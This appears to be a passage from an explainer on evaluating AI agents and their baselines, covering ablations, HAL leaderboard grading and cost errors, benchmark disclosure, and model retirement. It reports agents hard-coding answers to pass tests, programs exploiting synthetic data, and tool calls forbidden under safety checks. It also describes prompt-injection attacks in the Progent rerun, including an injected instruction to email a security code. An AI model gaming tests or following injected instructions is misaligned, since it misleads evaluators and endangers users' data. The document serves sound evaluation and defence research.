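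The study is less informative about individual parts. With ten runs per version, it could reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more, and removing any single part from the full scaffold changed the score by less than that. The effect of feedback may also depend on the scaffold. Replacing detailed feedback with an overall score raised the full scaffold's result from 0.794 to 0.832, but lowered the result without a scaffold from 0.846 to 0.811. Separate ablations of these two systems could therefore have led to opposite conclusions about detailed feedback.

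The minimal prompt's advantage did not carry over to a more realistic test. The scores in the table come from 15 synthetic datasets, and some runs produced programs that exploited them. In one run, the score on real data fell from 0.844 to 0.699 while the synthetic score kept rising. On 53 real datasets, the best program from the full scaffold scored 0.877, the best one-shot sample 0.876 and the best program from the minimal prompt 0.874. These are the best of many programs, so they don't show how well a typical run would do, but they suggest that the extra tokens improved the scores little or not at all.

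Smith preregistered the prediction that removing parts could not improve on the full scaffold, so the finding that simpler versions did better is exploratory, as Smith acknowledges. Four of the ten versions, including the minimal prompt, were also added to the plan later.

The study has one author and tests one model on one problem. A later part of the paper adds three code-evolution systems, but on the same DNA task. They scored between 0.852 and 0.862 on the real datasets. A variant of one of them reached 0.882, the highest score in the study, but two repeats scored 0.805 and 0.702.

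Smith provides good evidence that this scaffold was not worth its cost on the task tested. Gideoni and colleagues found something similar when they compared code evolution with simple sampling. Smith also concludes that language-model agents don't reason beyond what they learned in training, but that is far too broad a claim to base on one task.

### Why an ablated system can't replace an outside baseline

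If Smith had compared the ten versions only with one another, the minimal prompt would still have come first, but Smith would not have found that sampling could match or beat most of the other versions. An ablation compares a system only with versions of itself, so a buyer still needs to know how the system compares with the available alternatives.

An ablated system can be a very weak alternative, because its developers designed the remaining parts to work with the missing one. *YouRA* (2026) removed four components, one at a time, from an agent that carries out research. Each removal significantly lowered the overall score after Holm's correction. With two of the three models tested, removing either the shared record of evidence or the independent controller left the agent below both outside baselines. In those cases, the full system's lead over the ablated version was larger than its lead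 over agents that people could use instead.

A system with all its additions removed is sometimes a stronger baseline than outside systems. In the OpenFOAM test, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Code without any of their additions scored 0.681, while two agents designed specifically for OpenFOAM scored 0.516 and 0.379. The specialised agents were at a disadvantage because they ran in a restricted mode after their normal mode failed to produce usable results. The best version with additions scored 0.870, which is 0.354 higher than the better specialised agent but only 0.189 higher than plain Claude Code. The difference from plain Claude Code is the better estimate of what the additions contributed.

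## Having others reproduce the comparison

A team can give both systems equal budgets, repeat every run and test each component, and still publish a wrong result because of a fault in its own code. Outsiders can look for such faults in three ways, which catch different errors:

| Check | What stays the same | Errors it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading saved runs | What the agents did | Faulty grading, ungraded runs, wrong cost totals | An unfair setup or a lucky run |
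| Rerunning the original code | The code, prompts and model | A lucky run, missing files, undocumented settings | Faults in the code, which the rerun repeats |
| Repeating the test with another model or independently written code | The claim | Gains that depend on one model or one implementation | The cause of a different result, if several things changed |

Regrading takes by far the least compute, because no agent has to run again. It's only possible if the original team saved and published its runs.

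### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The largest public collection of such runs may be the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues built so that researchers wouldn't each have to write their own software for running agent benchmarks. An agent's developer supplies one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer, and each benchmark comes with its own tasks and grader. HAL's software starts an isolated environment for each task, records every model call, enforces time limits and sends the result to the grader. It can use hundreds of cloud machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours.

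The original study ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. By November 2026 the leaderboard's website listed 26,597 runs, and the team had stopped adding new models to focus on measuring reliability.

HAL reports the cost of each result beside its accuracy and draws an accuracy-cost curve for each of its nine benchmarks. Only one benchmark had its most expensive run on the curve. The language-model search of the logs that exposed the leaked τ-bench examples also found agents that hard-coded plausible answers to pass the tests and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. The team checked a sample of the findings by hand. Anyone can download the logs, which are encrypted to keep automated scrapers from collecting the benchmark answers.

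### A 13-point gap that closed after regrading

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) used those logs to check HAL's results on τ-bench's airline tasks. HAL had run nine models in both a scaffold written for the benchmark (Tool-Calling) and one meant for any benchmark (the Generalist). On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily have concluded that specialised agents are much better at this work.

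The gap came from the grading. τ-bench grades a conversation only if it ends with the agent handing the customer to a human or the simulated customer sending a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and quit. The simulated customer often didn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader never ran, and HAL recorded the attempt as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's.

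Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own grading rule to all of them. Across all its runs, the Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%. For the nine models tested in both scaffolds, the 13-point gap between the scaffolds disappeared.

Most of the correction came from tasks where the right result is an unchanged database. On such tasks, τ-bench can give credit for doing nothing, as the agent that sends empty replies showed. But the Generalist's score also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that require a change to the database, and in all 23 of the newly credited attempts the agent had made the required change.

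The tie is more certain than the results for individual models, since each model had only 40 to 82 Generalist attempts. The Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, mostly by small margins. Regrading under the same rule also doesn't correct faults in the rule. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on HAL's website, warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions.

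### Doubled costs and misattributed actions

Liu found two more errors in HAL. The software sometimes logged a model call twice, once for the library that sent it and once for the provider's client, and included both in the cost total. Costs were exactly doubled in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For example, HAL listed one run with Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99.

This error distorted cost comparisons because it affected some scaffolds more than others. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, HAL reported the right cost for all ten runs of the simplest agent but about twice the right cost for most runs of the two others. This exaggerated how much cheaper the simplest agent was. Some conclusions hold despite the error. The HAL website lists a tool-using agent with o3 at $111.11 and the simplest agent with o4-mini at $1.74, both with a score of 9.2%. Half the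 larger figure is still about 32 times the smaller one.

The other error was in the records of what agents did. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final database by carrying out the reference solution in the agent's environment, and HAL saved the grader's actions as if the agent had taken them. These actions appeared in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record contained the complete correct sequence. Anyone who used the records to count an agent's mistakes or to train another agent would have included the grader's actions.

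Liu reported the three errors to HAL's maintainers on 3 September 2026. On 7 October they replied that they had reproduced all three, and they added warnings to the website. The Generalist's airline scores now carry a note that they are lower bounds and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. As of 3 November, the scores and costs had not changed.

### Regrading can introduce errors

The fourth problem was in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. τ²-bench lets researchers regrade old runs with newer versions of its grader, and one release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded four older sets of runs, 77 of 800 results changed, and the models' scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points. A new system graded with the later version could therefore appear to beat a baseline graded with the earlier one purely because of the update.

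A bug did far more damage to some telecom results. The regrading program misread how an agent had produced four sets of saved runs, and rebuilt the test without the tools that the simulated customer needs. The scores for those sets fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. The program printed warnings about individual calls but still gave a final score. A similar set that the program read correctly kept its original score, which helped Liu locate the fault. Regraders can likewise check that they can reproduce some undisputed scores before they trust a changed one.

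Liu's own audit also needed a correction. Its first version used an overly simple rule to decide which attempts HAL had graded, and misclassified 73 of the Generalist's attempts.

Graders sometimes disagree even when none of them has a bug. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) regraded saved outputs under different published rules. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the pass rate was 34.2% or 13.3% depending on the definition of a pass. On τ-bench, whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher depended on the grader. Researchers can also use saved runs to study questions that the original study did not examine. In the records of GAP, a study of how safely agents use tools, 20.6% of the responses certified as safe came with forbidden tool calls.

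### Numbers that would have exposed the errors

Liu proposes that leaderboards publish a few extra details with every score:

- the share of attempts that the grader scored, with ungraded attempts counted separately from failures
- costs that count each model call once, plus the ratio between that total and the sum of all logged costs (a ratio of exactly 2 suggests double counting)
- a label on each recorded action for who took it: the agent, the simulated user or the grader
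- the version of the grader and the tasks, with a table of changes whenever someone regrades old runs
- a list of known errors inside the downloadable archive, since people who already have the files may never see a notice on a website

Most of these would take only a few lines of code. Readers would have seen the problem with the Generalist straight away if its result had been reported as "30% accuracy, 51% graded". Liu audited only two leaderboards, so it isn't clear how common such errors are. Still, other benchmarks have the features that caused them, such as grading that starts only when an agent ends its run in a particular way. Masters and colleagues also examined 50 widely used code repositories for training and testing models, and none reported failed or skipped runs beside its main score.

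### Rerunning the original code

Rerunning a comparison shows whether the published materials are complete and whether the original result was a fluke. Many attempts fail because the materials are incomplete. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models, none of which could be fully reproduced. The firewalls study had the same problem and had to copy the results for CaMeL and two other safeguards.

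Rerunning faulty code usually gives the same faulty result. In March 2026, Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard marked all 26 of its results as "verified", meaning that HAL's team had reproduced them. These results included the Generalist's scores, which were too low because half its attempts had not been graded.

A rerun should include the baseline, because the claim is about the difference between two systems. Even then, the difference is unlikely to match exactly. Suppose each system's overall score has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The original test and the rerun each contain one score for each system, so the change in the measured gain has a standard deviation of

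√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 points

About 95% of reruns would therefore find a gain within 4 points of the original. If a reported gain of 5 points shrinks to 2 in a rerun, the two results are consistent, but their average (3.5 points) is a better estimate than either. Most of HAL's own results came from a single run because of its high costs.

### Repeating the Progent test on a small open model

When Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, its rules on tool calls stopped nearly all attacks while preserving utility. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested whether this would hold for a much weaker model. They used Qwen2.5-7B, which anyone can download, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules.

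The test combined the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings with all of that setting's attacker goals. The researchers ran everything three times and averaged the results:

| | Banking | Slack | Workspace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success** | | | | |
| No safeguard | 19.0% | 58.3% | 0.0% | 25.8% |
| Progent | 1.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
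| **Utility under attack** | | | | |
| No safeguard | 31.9% | 47.5% | 56.3% | 45.2% |
| Progent | 31.9% | 20.8% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 31.0% | 19.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent still improved security with the small model, Qwen, but it no longer did so with little loss of utility. Utility under attack fell by 18 points on average, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Qwen may be bad at writing rules, but the experiment can't confirm this because it changed the agent and the rule-writer together. Keeping Qwen as the agent and having GPT-4o write the rules would help show which change was responsible.

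The workspace results don't show whether Progent stops attacks. Attacks never succeeded there even without a safeguard, so a useless safeguard would also have had a 0% attack success rate. Narisetty and colleagues checked that the attacks were reaching the agent. In one calendar task, for example, the agent read an injected instruction to email out a security code, ignored it and listed the user's appointments. The agent could carry out three of the six attacker goals when asked directly, so at least some of the attacks failed because it ignored the injected instructions.

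Without the workspace tasks, average attack success falls from about 39% to 6%, a reduction of 32 points instead of 22. The workspace tasks are still evidence of lost utility, though, because Progent halved utility on them without preventing any attacks.

The 2.6% figure is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. The researchers wrote one attack template, which presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already approved. They hoped this would get the rule-writing model to allow the action, but suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to attempt it. They could have tested this by running the same attack on the unprotected agent, but didn't. If we count whichever attack did better in each setting, Progent's average attack success rate is 4.8%.

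Eight user tasks per setting is also a small sample. The three runs gave very similar averages, but they all used the same tasks. The travel setting is missing because the small model kept getting stuck in long loops. LaunchSafe builds its own security products on the same general approach as Progent, so it has a commercial interest in its success, although it did report the loss of utility. The researchers used Progent's published code, so any fault in it would have affected their results too.

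The study compared Progent only with an unprotected agent. An operator would also want to know how Progent compares with AgentDojo's much cheaper tool filter on the same small model.

### What benchmark papers leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried to find out why two reports' SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still didn't know which score to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and one of the scaffolds had changed in the meantime.

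In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), they checked how much twelve well-known papers reveal about their evaluations. Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks and four introduced older benchmarks that need no agent, such as multiple-choice questions. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas:

| Area | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
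|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and environment | 0.44 | – |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact container image. AgentBench scored highest of the eight, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table, the agent average is slightly lower (0.36) without the scaffold category, which applies only to agents. This contradicts their suggestion that the category pulls the average down.

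A single auditor scored every paper in one pass, and some scores were judgement calls. For example, the auditor gave SWE-bench 0 for its scaffold, although the paper tested models without one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a second auditor might change two or three scores. Changing three of the agent papers' scores by half a point each would move their average by about 0.04, so the gap between the two groups would remain. But twelve papers are too few to represent the field. All of them introduced benchmarks, so the audit doesn't measure how well papers that claim a better agent describe their baselines.

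### What to release

These cases suggest what a team should publish with a comparison:

| Item | What to include | Why others need it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved runs | Every message, tool call, result and timestamp, for both systems | To regrade the runs and look for shortcuts |
| Container image | The image and its digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents | A label such as "latest" can later point to a different image |
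| Prompts | The full text, including tool descriptions and worked examples | To find hints that only one system received |
| Model version | The exact version, provider, settings and dates of the runs | A provider can change the model behind a name |
| Grader version | The code, the task version and the grader's decision on each run | An update can move scores by several points |
| Costs | Tokens read and written, tool calls, running time and the prices used | To compare the systems at current prices |
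| Failed runs | The number that crashed, timed out or went ungraded, and how they affected the score | To separate software faults from wrong answers |
| Baseline configuration | All of the above for the baseline, plus how much tuning it received | To judge whether the baseline was strong |

Developers often treat the baseline as background and omit its details, but a reported gain is the difference between the new system's score and the baseline's. A reader who has only the new system's code can check that system's score but can't verify the gain over the baseline.

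*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the grader's input and instructions as well as its decision. It gives an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The grader accepted too narrow a range of answers, which understated the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. On the HAL website, that model's score with Claude Code is 77.8% from the automatic grader and 95.5% after manual corrections.

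Failed runs are easy to overlook because software often records them as wrong answers. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an agent that exceeds its provider's limit on requests. If the agent neither retries nor reports the error, the benchmark counts a failure unrelated to the agent's ability.

Some teams can't release everything because their logs contain private data or answers that would spoil the benchmark. Masters and colleagues propose that these teams list what they left out and why. A team can also encrypt its logs, as HAL does, or let an outside auditor regrade them privately.

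### When a hosted model is withdrawn or changed

Even a complete release may not be enough to rerun a comparison that used a model on a company's servers. As *When the Model Retires* (2026) explains, every request to such a model fails once the provider shuts it down, so users can't keep running an old version as they could with ordinary software.

Dong and colleagues examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of the 20,575 that used models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% used at least one version that the provider had retired or scheduled for retirement by June 2026, and 34.3% used one that was already retired. Only 14% of the mentions of these models gave an exact version. In biomedicine, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports an average gap of 546 days between a paper's publication and the retirement of a model it used.

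Models with downloadable weights are safer for reproducing a comparison, but only if someone keeps a copy and can run it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight open models through a hosting service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks, so nobody can rerun the study as designed. Others can still check the analysis of the 293 raw outputs that Sarkar saved.

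A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect this by sending the same short prompt every hour and recording the probabilities the model gives for the next token. Over more than four months, this method found 37 suspected changes across 189 hosted models. Of the suspected changes, 34 were in models with open weights, possibly because hosting companies had changed how they ran them. Kapoor and colleagues found that the routing service OpenRouter could by default send successive requests to copies of a model stored at different numerical precisions.

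Evaluators can reduce the effect of a model change on the comparison by alternating runs of the new system and the baseline, so that the change affects both. They can also send a few fixed prompts before, during and after the test. If the responses shift suddenly, evaluators should compare only runs from the same side of the shift. Including one open-weight model and keeping a copy of its weights lets others rerun that part of the comparison later.

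Once a model is no longer available, researchers can still regrade its saved runs. To test the claim again, they need to run both the new system and the baseline on a replacement model. Running only the new system would credit it with any improvement in the model. If the gain persists, the evidence for it is stronger because it has appeared with two models. If it disappears, the original result may have been wrong, or the newer model may perform just as well without the new system. Researchers can help decide between these explanations by checking whether the gain still appears on an open-weight model from the original test.
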